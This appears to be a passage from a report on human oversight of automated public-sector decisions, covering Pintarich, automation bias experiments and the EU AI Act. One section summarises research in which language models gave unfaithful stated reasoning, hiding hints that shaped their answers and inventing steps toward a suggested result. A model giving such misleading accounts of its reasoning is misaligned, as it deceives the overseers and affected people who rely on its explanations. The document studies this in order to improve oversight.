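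All three appeal judges agreed with him that the letter naturally meant the lump sum would clear the whole debt. But two of them ruled against him, holding in paragraph 140 that a decision to waive the interest required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He did not think he could, because he wrongly believed that a more senior officer had to approve any waiver above A$75,000.

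Justice Kerr, dissenting, would have asked whether the official's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision (paragraph 52). Under that test, a letter still expresses a decision if the official who dictated it signs it without noticing that the typist has changed the outcome. So does a court order that fails to say what the judge intended. A tax demand from a dog catcher would not, because a dog catcher does not appear to have the power to issue one. Kerr added that the legal concept of a decision "cannot be static", since computers were already making many decisions without any human mental process.

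The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair, but thought such circumstances were unlikely to arise often. Kerr doubted that they would be so rare. So did Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, who cited a list of 29 legal provisions that let computers make decisions on behalf of Australian officials. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal.

The judges' agreement about the letter's wording is hard to reconcile with Bender and Koller's definition of meaning. No official intended to tell Pintarich that his interest was gone, but Pintarich, his bank and three judges could all read the letter that way because its words have a public meaning. The judges disagreed instead about whether clear words on an official letterhead were enough to make a decision.

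Kerr has the better argument where someone has relied on a letter in good faith. The recipient cannot know what the official who sent it was thinking, and the majority's rule let the tax office benefit from its own failure to check. The rule might sometimes help a benefits claimant. If nobody has reached a conclusion about her claim, the benefits office has not refused it and still owes her a decision. But a court that reviews only decisions might then find nothing to review.

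The majority's test would also do little to improve review. A caseworker who thinks "red box, so refuse" has reached a conclusion by a mental process, however poor. The test excludes officials who, like Celantano, did not consider the question at all, but not those who considered it for two seconds.

A European office could not use the majority's reasoning to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR either. The article refers to a "decision based solely on automated processing", so it assumes that a decision can exist without a human mental process. The Court of Justice later confirmed in SCHUFA that "decision" has a broad meaning there.

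### Laws that let a computer decide

A legislature can avoid the difficulty in *Pintarich* by providing that a computer's output counts as an official's decision. Australia had 46 such provisions by 2024, according to a submission to a Senate committee, *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026). As introduced, a 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, went further by allowing the scheme's chief executive to arrange for computer programs to exercise a discretion, make an evaluative judgment or form a "state of mind". Brennan and colleagues knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly automated discretionary decisions. In July the House of Representatives agreed to amendments, including one on the transparency of automated decisions (Australian Government, *Changes to the NDIS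 Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill*, 2026). Parliament passed the bill in August (Weisenberger, *Robodebt encore?*, 2026).

A statute can give a computer's output the legal effect that an official's state of mind would have had, even though it cannot give the computer a state of mind. Searle's later book *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) explains that a piece of paper counts as money in a certain context because people collectively accept that it does. An output can count as a refusal in the same way. The claim that an output has no legal effect until a person interprets it is therefore only partly right. An institution has to make the rule that gives outputs their effect, but after that no person has to look at any particular case.

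Legislatures can also prohibit automation, as Biber notes Germany does for administrative acts that require discretion. An example from Brennan and colleagues shows why discretion is a plausible criterion. If a law gives a benefit to everyone whom a particular database lists as a citizen, the legislature has already settled what the database entry means, and an official who looks it up by hand adds nothing. If the law gives the benefit to citizens at risk of poverty, someone has to evaluate each applicant's circumstances. The fraud tool's score is like the second case, because "reasonable suspicion" also requires an evaluation.

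### What is left for the reviewer to interpret

If the caseworker supplies the meaning of a flag, then the caseworker who checks it is making a judgment rather than verifying an existing suspicion. A caseworker who ticks "suspicion confirmed" is asserting that there are grounds to suspect this claimant, and so needs grounds to confirm a flag as much as to reject one. Because the office's form requires reasons only for clearing a claim, the flag is presumed true until someone disproves it.

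An office could also misuse the idea that no output amounts to a suspicion until a person treats it as one, by arguing that every refusal therefore contains a human judgment and Article 22 never applies. This argument fails under Bygrave's test, which requires a person to have real influence on the outcome. Someone who merely clicks to make a score official has no such influence.

The more serious problem is that other people may have decided what the output means before the caseworker sees it. The supplier has chosen what the tool predicts, the manager has set the threshold, and the designer has chosen the label. The caseworker reads "suspected fraud" and ticks a box that repeats it. To disagree, the caseworker would have to know that the tool predicts corrections, not fraud, and that information isn't on the screen.

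In some real systems, the rules prevent the reviewer from overriding the output. Since July 2024 Australia has used a tool to assess older people for funded care, and Brennan and colleagues report that the human assessors must accept its results. They expected similar limits in the disability assessments that the government announced in 2025. An assessor would interview the disabled person but could not change the support plan that the tool generated, only request another assessment with different inputs. An agency spokesperson said that this was "not an automated system" because trained assessors would conduct the assessments. Brennan and colleagues reply that human involvement makes a system less automated only if the human has real power over the outcome.

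Both have a point. An interviewer who decides how to record that someone can wash but cannot safely get out of the bath is interpreting that person's life, and the record may greatly affect the plan. But the interviewer has no say in how much the answers count. So a person can do skilled and conscientious work in a process without reviewing its result.

The benefits office could give some of the interpreting back to the caseworker. Instead of "suspected fraud", the screen could show that the tool predicts corrections, that 70 in 100 claims with this score need one, and that 28 in 100 involve fraud. The caseworker could then read the score correctly, but could not change a badly chosen target by reviewing files one at a time. Besides examining its caseworkers, the office would need a second kind of review, in which the people who chose the target, threshold and label justify those choices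 to someone with the power to reverse them.

### Language models that state their reasons

A language model can produce a sentence instead of a score, for example "The declared rent is twice the rent on the lease." Many models also write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. Such text may not reflect what produced the answer, even though it seems to need no further interpretation and resembles what the reasons reading requires. Researchers call stated reasoning "faithful" if it reflects what produced the answer.

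In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that the reasoning a model writes out is often not a faithful account of how it reached its answer. They consider reasoning faithful only if it includes every important cause of the answer and the answer really depends on the steps. They review several experiments in which the reasoning failed this standard. In one, researchers reordered the multiple-choice options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct answer always appeared in the same position. The models followed this pattern on new questions even when it led to wrong answers, which lowered their accuracy by up to 36%. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

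In another experiment in 2025, researchers put a suggested answer into the question. The models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. A third group examined a model's internal computations while it worked on a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model worked backwards from 4 and made up an intermediate value of 0.8 that would lead to it.

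These experiments used models that are now old, and Barez and colleagues cite a warning that tests with hints can overstate the problem. But the problem has not disappeared. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) presents a case in which a misleading hint changes the answer while the written reasoning stays almost the same and never mentions the hint.

How far one can rely on a model's stated reasoning seems to depend on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to reach the answer, as it might in a long calculation. In other research, models kept writing reasons long after settling on an answer. A model can probably classify a benefit claim as suspicious without writing anything down, so it may well not have needed the reasons it gives for a flag. The caseworker may also see only a short explanation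 instead of the full reasoning, and *Lie to Me* (2026) mentions evidence that a model's internal reasoning can be more faithful than its visible output.

However, the office can test the reasons the model gives. *Position* (2026), a paper on training language models to be consistent with themselves, describes a method that changes whatever the model called decisive and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. Staff could correct the rent in a copy of the file and run the model again. If the model still flags the claim, the rent alone did not produce the flag. Developers can also use such tests in training, so later models may state their reasons more faithfully.

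For a single refusal, the faithfulness of the AI's stated reason may matter less than it seems, because the caseworker can treat that reason as a lead and check it. The caseworker can compare the claim form with the lease, ask the claimant to explain any discrepancy and, if the claimant has no good answer, adopt the discrepancy as a ground for refusal.

Faithfulness matters a great deal for detecting discrimination. If a foreign name influenced the model's output but its explanation cited the rent, and the rent really was wrong, neither the caseworker nor a court would have any reason to look at the name. A bare score of 0.7 would also hide the name's influence, but it would at least be obvious that the score explained nothing.

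Fluent AI-written reasons also make token review harder to detect. A caseworker who refuses a claim based on a score has to write something about the claimant, but one who receives a well-written paragraph can simply sign it, and the file will look as if somebody had weighed the case. If a language model drafted a letter that mistakenly granted a claim, and the caseworker sent it unread, the office would be in the same position as the Australian tax office in 2014. The majority in *Pintarich* thought this would seldom happen, but it could happen every week in an office that used a language model to draft all its letters.

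## Experiments on whether reviewers correct AI errors, 2019 to 2026

A benefits office that gives its caseworkers full authority, enough time and an accurate label on the screen may still not know whether they catch the tool's mistakes. Researchers have tested this in laboratories and looked for evidence in agency records. They have generally found that people correct fewer errors than legislators expect and sometimes add errors of their own. But the results vary widely with the task, and most experiments left out things that a good caseworker would have, such as a way to get more information.

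### What oversight policies assume

Green's 2022 review of 41 oversight policies relied on research up to 2021. Twenty policies restrict decisions made solely by machine, as Article 22 does. Another fourteen emphasize officials' discretion to depart from an algorithm's advice, and the remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input. None of those seven defines the word precisely, but Green found three conditions in them. Reviewers must be able to override the output, must understand how the system produced it, and must weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on the output.

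Green then compared each condition with the evidence. Many officials can already override algorithms, but they tend to do it badly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes experiments that Green ran with Yiling Chen in 2019, in which participants decided on pretrial case files with and without an algorithmic risk score. Such scores can make people's predictions more accurate, but the participants usually misjudged when to depart from them and showed racial bias in how they used them. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Police in London, by contrast, trusted live facial recognition too much, judging its matches to be correct at three times the true rate.

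The evidence on understanding was no better. Explanations sometimes led people to trust an algorithm more when it was wrong, and in one study even explanations with no basis in how the algorithm worked had this effect. Automation bias, which can keep reviewers from weighing all the information, persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the output. People who saw a risk score also gave risk more weight relative to other considerations, apparently without noticing. In the benefits office, a red box could make fraud seem like the only issue, even if the caseworker must also consider whether refusing the claim would leave a family without food.

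Green did cite one evaluation that had the opposite result. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff screen reports of child abuse and neglect with the help of a risk score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined their decisions when the score was wrong and found that they overrode many of the errors. The county asks for a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides, so staff had a reason to let errors pass. Screeners have the caller's account as well as the score, which may explain why they did better than most participants in laboratory experiments.

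### Professionals with a discriminatory adviser

After Green's review, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) ran the largest European experiment on the subject, testing whether human oversight prevents discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

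The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play applicants. Each applicant added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes, as a stand-in for work. Each also received 100 units of experimental currency, worth about €4.30, as a stand-in for a loan. This money tripled in value, and the applicant then chose how much to send back to the lender. The researchers trained models on these results to predict who would work well or repay. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

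In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking chose between applicants in 12 pairs. 460 of the professionals worked without AI, 474 saw grades from a fair model and 477 saw grades from a generic model. The screen showed how much each characteristic had contributed to a grade, and the researchers warned the group using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Part of the professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

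The professionals paid little attention to the models. Even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They were no more likely to follow a fair model than a discriminatory one. Most would have earned significantly more by following either model.

The models still changed who got the job or the loan. Professionals working without AI tended to favour women. Those using the fair model did not, and those using the generic model discriminated against women. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italian applicants, and the fair model did not remove people's existing nationality bias. So frequent disagreement with a model does not protect the people it disfavours. A small influence on each choice was enough to reverse the gender bias across the group, even though the professionals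 were free to disregard the model and received a warning and an explanation of every grade.

The stakes were low, since participants faced no consequences for a bad hire. But the follow-up interviews suggest that some of the same pressures exist at work. The 13 professionals who took part saw themselves as representing their employer's perspective and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override, and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right.

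### Following advice that confirms a belief

People may also follow AI advice mainly when it agrees with what they already think, which researchers call selective adherence. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for this in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants in all three were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert who gave the same advice, so the experiments found no automation bias. In the second experiment, the 904 participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, did not reproduce this result. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud with the help of a discriminatory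 algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to such bias.

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen's *'Just like I thought'* (2023) found a related pattern among Dutch police officers, who trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgment. An experienced officer may have good grounds to distrust a surprising recommendation. But if reviewers accept only recommendations that match their own view, the AI cannot correct their mistakes, and their review does not protect the affected person from a prejudice they share with the AI.

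Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals in their experiment followed the generic model more often when its preferences matched their own. This is weak evidence of selective adherence, because a professional who prefers male applicants will often agree with a model that favours them, even if the professional ignores its recommendations. The professionals' own preferences did not influence their choices more strongly when they had AI support, which is a more direct test. The experiment therefore shows that prejudiced people overrode a fair model, but it does not show that AI made their prejudice stronger.

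### When people make the AI's answers worse

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare experiments with different scoring, they used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

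On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI at the task (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

In two tasks from the same group of experiments, the researchers used the same interface and pool of participants, and an AI that was right 73% of the time.

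| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the hotel review task, people's interventions caused a net loss of four correct answers in every hundred. In the bird task, people and AI corrected each other's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. This hypothesis fits both results. If it is right, agency staff may be poor at judging when to overrule a tool, because agencies often buy tools that they expect to predict better than their staff do.

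These averages should be read with caution because they cover very different tasks and the effects varied widely between experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, 2025) later re-examined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The typical study was also a single session of 30 cases with no practice or feedback, so participants had little chance to find out when the AI was reliable.

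Studies with feedback tended to have better results (g = 0.12) than studies without it (g = −0.17), although neither average was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its outputs. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30) but again uncertain. People may find an explanation persuasive whether or not it is right, and feedback lets them learn which explanations to believe.

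None of the 74 papers assigned feedback at random, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary it directly. But the finding fits what the JRC's professionals asked for, and it points to a gap in the benefits office, where a caseworker who refuses an honest claimant may never learn of the mistake unless the claimant appeals, perhaps a year later and to a different department. Someone would have to send the result back to the caseworker.

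Most laboratory reviewers had the same information as the AI. The JRC deliberately limited its models to what the professionals could see. Berger and colleagues cite an argument that, in some experiments, even a perfectly rational participant could not have identified the correct answer. A caseworker who asks a claimant for payslips is in a much better position, because the payslips may show whether the AI's recommendation is correct. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against cursory review, but much weaker evidence against review in which someone investigates.

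### What override rates can and cannot show

Real agencies seldom know how many of their decisions are right, but they can count how often staff reject a recommendation. In Poland's profiling of the unemployed, overworked clerks rejected the computer's result in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. According to *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025), policy, organisation, professionalism and technology shaped how Polish clerks oversaw the algorithm, so their oversight did not depend only on their own attentiveness.

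The 1% override rate may understate the clerks' influence. The profile depended partly on a computer-based interview with preset answers. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, the question about a person's main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers. A clerk who helped someone choose between two of them could affect the profile before the computer calculated it, and a count of overrides would not include that influence.

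In Spain, police use an algorithm called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. An external audit cited by the European Data Protection Supervisor found that officers followed the algorithm's recommendations in 95% of cases. In Kentucky, judges at first adjusted to a new risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back toward their old habits, so the rate at which reviewers follow a tool in its first year may be a poor guide to the rate in its third.

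Whether a low override rate is a problem depends on how often the tool is wrong. If 99 in 100 Polish profiles had been right, clerks who corrected 1 in 100 could have been doing their job perfectly, although their workloads make that unlikely. In the benefits office, 360 of the 500 flags are wrong. If caseworkers overturn 1% of flags, they clear at most five honest claimants and leave at least 355 under suspicion. A very low override rate can therefore show that review is failing if the tool's error rate is known.

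A high override rate proves much less, because a caseworker who overturned 300 of the 500 flags at random would have the same rate as one who overturned 300 after reading each file carefully.

| | Random choice | Careful reading |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 60% | 60% |
| Honest claimants cleared | 216 of 360 | 290 of 360 |
| Fraudulent claims cleared | 84 of 140 | 10 of 140 |
| Honest claimants still flagged | 144 | 70 |
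| Fraudulent claims still flagged | 56 | 130 |

The careful caseworker has the same override rate but leaves half as many honest people under suspicion and catches more than twice as much fraud. A caseworker who cleared all 140 fraudulent claims and only 160 honest ones would also have a 60% override rate, but would leave 200 honest people flagged. At that rate, anywhere from 60 to 200 honest claimants could still be under suspicion.

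To tell these caseworkers apart, the office needs to know how often each one overturns wrong flags and how often each overturns correct ones. These rates are about 81% and 7% for the careful caseworker, and both 60% for the random one. The office can estimate them by slipping files with known answers into the queue. Out of 50 honest and 50 fraudulent test files, the careful caseworker would clear about 40 honest and 4 fraudulent ones, while the random one would clear about 30 of each. This difference is large enough to notice, but the test files would have to resemble real ones closely.

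Green also objects to policies that ask staff to override an algorithm regularly. People are poor at picking out bad outputs, so an agency that distrusts its algorithm enough to need many overrides should improve it or stop using it. This criticism applies fairly to the benefits office, unless a flag leads only to a letter asking for documents.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Because of automation bias, a person may fail to act when the system gives no alert, or may follow an alert that other evidence contradicts. In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms along with an AI's suggestions. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly among radiologists at every level of experience. In an experiment with 220 clinicians who were choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations were especially harmful when they came with short, easily readable explanations.

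*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research showing that time pressure and complex tasks make deference more likely. At five minutes a file, the office's 500 flags take about 42 hours, just over one caseworker's week. At 45 minutes a file, which might be enough to check the documents and write to the claimant, they take 375 hours, or ten weeks. A manager who allows one week for the work has largely decided what kind of review the claimants will get. The paper also cites a finding that people defer less when they expect to answer publicly for their decisions. This expectation may reduce deference more among elected judges than among caseworkers whom nobody outside the office knows.

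Reviewers also become less attentive when errors are rare. The present tool doesn't have this problem because its errors turn up in most files. But if only one flag in 191 were wrong, a caseworker might confirm more than a hundred correct flags before reaching the honest claimant's file, and would by then reasonably expect another correct one. Improving the tool therefore protects most people better but makes human review less reliable for the few people the tool still gets wrong.

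The last mechanism works over years. Bainbridge also warned that people's skills can deteriorate once a machine does part of their job. Caseworkers who have only checked flags may not know what an ordinary seasonal worker's file looks like, unlike predecessors who assessed claims from the beginning. Green adds that judging a prediction's quality can be harder than making one, so an office that keeps its staff only as checkers may give them a harder task while taking away their practice at assessing claims.

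### Testing review before relying on it

The EDPS organised its 2025 report around twelve assumptions it considers unsafe. Two concern the technology, namely that a system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected and that it will hand unusual cases to a person. Seven concern how people and machines interact, including that automation does not influence human judgment, that staff have real authority to override, that people and machines work better together, and that explanations improve oversight. The last three are that reviewers know what to do, are able to do it, and have suitable intentions.

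The EDPS's evidence against these assumptions is uneven. It cites controlled experiments on automation bias and explanations, but for other assumptions it relies on individual failures, which show that an assumption can be false but not how often it is. These include the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the British exam regulator's 2020 grading algorithm, whose external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used it.

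Several of its proposals address the mechanisms directly. Reviewers can record a preliminary judgment before they see the AI's. Green also considered this promising, and it would let the office measure deference by counting how often caseworkers abandoned a correct first view. Training can include examples of the system's errors, which research suggests can reduce automation bias, though Green's sources indicate that training cannot eliminate it. Airport security uses planted test cases, with software that inserts images of fictional threats into X-ray scans at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows screeners whether they caught them. This keeps screeners alert and gives them feedback that most participants in the experiments never had.

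The EDPS also recommends having two people check critical decisions. Suppose one caseworker misses half of the 360 wrong flags, leaving 180 honest claimants flagged. If a second caseworker works separately, can also clear claims and misses half of the wrong flags at random, that number falls to 90, although more fraudulent claims will also get through. But if the same misleading label causes both to miss the same files, the second check corrects no more errors. A second reviewer who knows the first one's decision may defer to that colleague as well as to the machine.

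An office with too many outputs to check may review only a sample. The EDPS warns that this finds errors after people have suffered them and leaves everyone outside the sample unprotected. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), an exploratory experiment on AI assurance in public services, makes the point that the rules for choosing which outputs people review matter even when the reviewers are excellent. It did not test how well anyone reviewed the outputs.

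Green would go further and put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to explain in writing why it suits the decision and show evidence that the planned oversight works. He would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, regardless. For other uses, he would let the agency rely mainly on the algorithm if the decision requires little discretion and tests have shown the algorithm to be reliable. People should decide alone if the decision requires much discretion and the algorithm is unreliable. In cases between these, people should decide by default, and the agency may add the algorithm only if experiments show that people decide better with it.

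Those experiments would start in a laboratory with ordinary people, who are quick to recruit, and then move to the agency's own staff. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve new surveillance technology. The agency would keep monitoring after approval, which the Kentucky judges show is necessary.

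These tests would be expensive for a small municipality, and a laboratory trial may not predict behaviour in a busy office. But agencies often use the same few products, so they could share the tests. A trial that measured how many wrong flags caseworkers overturned would also cost little compared with reopening hundreds of refusals. The proposal's main strength is that an agency would find out that its review was useless before anyone depended on it.

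### When the AI is more accurate than the reviewer

Some people would go further and conclude from the same evidence that if an AI is more accurate than its reviewers, their overrides may mostly add errors, and a law requiring review may harm the people it is meant to protect.

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients step by step. On very hard cases from a medical journal, the system found the right diagnosis 83% of the time, against 36% for doctors with reference materials (Microsoft AI, *Building Medical Superintelligence*, 2026). On more typical emergency cases the figures were 80% and 47%. The doctors were generalists (Revell, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, 2026). The cases were simulations, and *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes,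 2026) notes that the study did not establish what would happen to patients.

The study compared doctors with AI but did not ask them to review its diagnoses. A rough estimate of the effect of review assumes that a doctor is equally likely to be right whether or not the AI is right. In 100 of the hard cases, the AI gets 17 wrong, and the doctor would be right in about 6 of those. The AI gets the other 83 right, and the doctor would be wrong in about 53 of them. A doctor who overrode the AI at every disagreement would therefore correct about 6 errors and introduce about 53. Doctors would have to be very selective about overriding the AI to improve on its accuracy, and the hotel-review experiment suggests that people who are worse at a task are also worse at choosing when to intervene.

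This is a sound argument about error correction, and defenders of review should accept it where the facts support it. It does not apply to the invented benefits office, whose tool is wrong about 72% of the people it flags. It also does not apply where the reviewer can add information that the AI did not have, rather than only interpret the same facts. For example, a doctor may remember that a patient stopped taking a drug last week.

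Review can also serve dignity, responsibility and individual justice, whatever its effect on accuracy. The experiments can at least measure how much accuracy is lost in pursuing those aims. In the hotel-review task, keeping people in charge led to four fewer correct answers in every hundred. Someone might reasonably accept that loss when deciding whether to call a person dishonest, but not when deciding which disease to treat.

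Accuracy can also conflict with rights. In the JRC's experiment, the generic hiring model was correct about 91% of the time in the researchers' tests and the fair one about 85%, because gender and nationality helped to predict performance. A recruiter who refused to mark a woman down because of her gender would have treated her as equality law requires but made the predictions less accurate. That override would count as an error if it were judged only against the model's target.

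*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) makes a similar point about the Act, under which oversight covers risks to fundamental rights as well as inaccurate outputs. In its hiring example, the person overseeing the system should apply EU non-discrimination law, not the developer's statistical definition of fairness. Courts have mostly decided what counts as discrimination from the context, so there may be no agreed correct answer to score the reviewer against. This weakens the accuracy objection, but also makes it harder to prove that a reviewer has done well. A benefits office can count how many honest claimants kept their benefits, but people may still dispute whether it treated them fairly.

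## The AI Act's duty of effective oversight, 2021 to 2027

Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the AI Act names automation bias and requires the designers of high-risk systems to plan for it. Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee such a system while it is running. But it does not define "effectively" or provide a way to measure it, and it mostly leaves open whether anyone must look at a particular case. Article 14 does not apply yet, because an amendment of July 2026 postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 or later.

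### What an overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* first requires high-risk systems to be designed with suitable controls and screens, so that people can oversee them throughout their use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It is meant particularly for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. The supplier of the benefits office's tool therefore could not use caseworkers' checks as an excuse for neglecting the tool's accuracy.

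Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider could build in a screen that shows how often flags are wrong, and could instruct the office to write to claimants before refusing their claims.

Paragraph 4 lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

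- understand the system's relevant capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and deal with malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, especially where the system makes recommendations to people who decide;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

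This is mostly the authority reading, though it covers information in more detail than the data protection regulators did in 2018. The red box reading "suspected fraud" would be hard to reconcile with the duty on interpretation, since the tool predicts corrections, not fraud. The duty on automation bias is weaker than it looks because it concerns awareness, and a provider could arguably comply by putting a warning on the screen. In the experiments, people who had received explicit warnings still deferred to wrong outputs.

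Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database). If stadium software identified a visitor as someone banned from attending, staff could not act on the identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority had separately verified and confirmed it. The two-person rule does not apply where EU or national law considers it disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, which include some of the uses in which a wrong identification can do the most harm.

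The Commission's proposal of April 2021 already contained the five abilities, but the legislators changed several details. The proposal would have required overseers to "fully understand" the system, while the final text requires them to "properly understand" its "relevant" capacities and limits. This is more realistic for a caseworker using a large model, but it also gives providers more room to decide what is relevant. The legislators added the word "separately" to the two-person check and created the exception for police and border authorities. They also made it a binding duty for deployers to use competent overseers with authority, which the proposal had mentioned in its preamble, and added a right to an explanation.

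### Who has to provide what

Article 14 would achieve little if an office bought a well-designed system and then forbade its staff to override it, as some Polish managers did. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months.

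The list does not mention time, which largely determines what a caseworker can do, but "necessary support" could include it. An inspector could argue that a reviewer given five minutes for a file that takes 45 lacks the necessary support. The office would cite paragraph 3, which preserves its freedom to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. The inspector has the better case, because that freedom does not extend to providing too few resources, but the Act does not settle the point.

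The 2026 amendment weakened a related duty. The Act had required organisations to ensure that staff who work with any AI system, high-risk or not, had a sufficient understanding of AI. Now organisations must only "take measures to support" that understanding, without guaranteeing a particular level. According to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones. Mondaq reported that the EU's data protection authorities had recommended keeping the obligation on companies. The change does not affect Article 26, so overseers of high-risk systems must still be competent. The weaker duty may matter more for staff who use a system but are not formally responsible for overseeing it.

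Providers may also lack the information that overseers need. Punzi and colleagues examined recruitment software built on another company's general-purpose language model. The software provider is responsible for complying with the Act, but the model's developer may keep technical details secret, and even an openly available model can be hard to understand. The employer using the software then struggles to oversee a system that the provider cannot fully explain. As amended, Article 25(4) requires the provider and the model's supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. A small software provider may have little bargaining power in that negotiation.

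### Does anyone have to review a given case?

In general, neither article obliges anyone to do so. Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to override an output "in any particular situation", and Article 26 requires the deployer to choose a suitable overseer. A power to intervene in every case is compatible with looking at very few of them. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, makes the same point: the Act requires that a human be able to override, and not that one be present. (Bauer runs a compliance consultancy.)

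The two exceptions both concern biometrics. One is the two-person check. The other, Article 26(10), bars police who search recorded footage for a suspect from basing a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the system's output. This rule has no exemption for cases where a second reviewer would be disproportionate.

Suppose the benefits office lets its tool refuse all 500 flagged claims automatically, while one well-trained supervisor watches the figures and can stop the process at any time. The office might satisfy Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, if one supervisor is enough given the risks. It would still break Article 22 of the GDPR unless an exception applied, because the AI Act expressly leaves the GDPR unaffected. Conversely, if caseworkers examined every file thoroughly, the refusals would fall outside Article 22, but the office could still break the AI Act if nobody there understood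 the tool's limits.

| | Article 22 GDPR | Articles 14 and 26 AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What brings the rule into play | A decision with serious effects in which no person took a real part | A high-risk system, whoever makes the decision |
| Who has the duty | The controller | The provider and the deployer |
| What the human does | Takes part in the decision, or intervenes on request | Supervises the system in use |
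| Effect of adding a genuine reviewer | The rule no longer applies | The rule still applies |

Under the AI Act, an office therefore gains little by describing token checks as real. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 say that human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change the system's purpose or area of use. Bauer reads the draft more narrowly, as denying an exemption where the person cannot in fact overturn the output, but that reading also gives no exemption for token checks.

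### The gate and the switch

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the two laws call for different kinds of human involvement, and that the AI Act's kind may protect people better. They distinguish the two kinds by what would happen if the person did nothing. The involvement is constitutive if no decision could then be made, and corrective if the system would decide anyway but the person could prevent or change the result.

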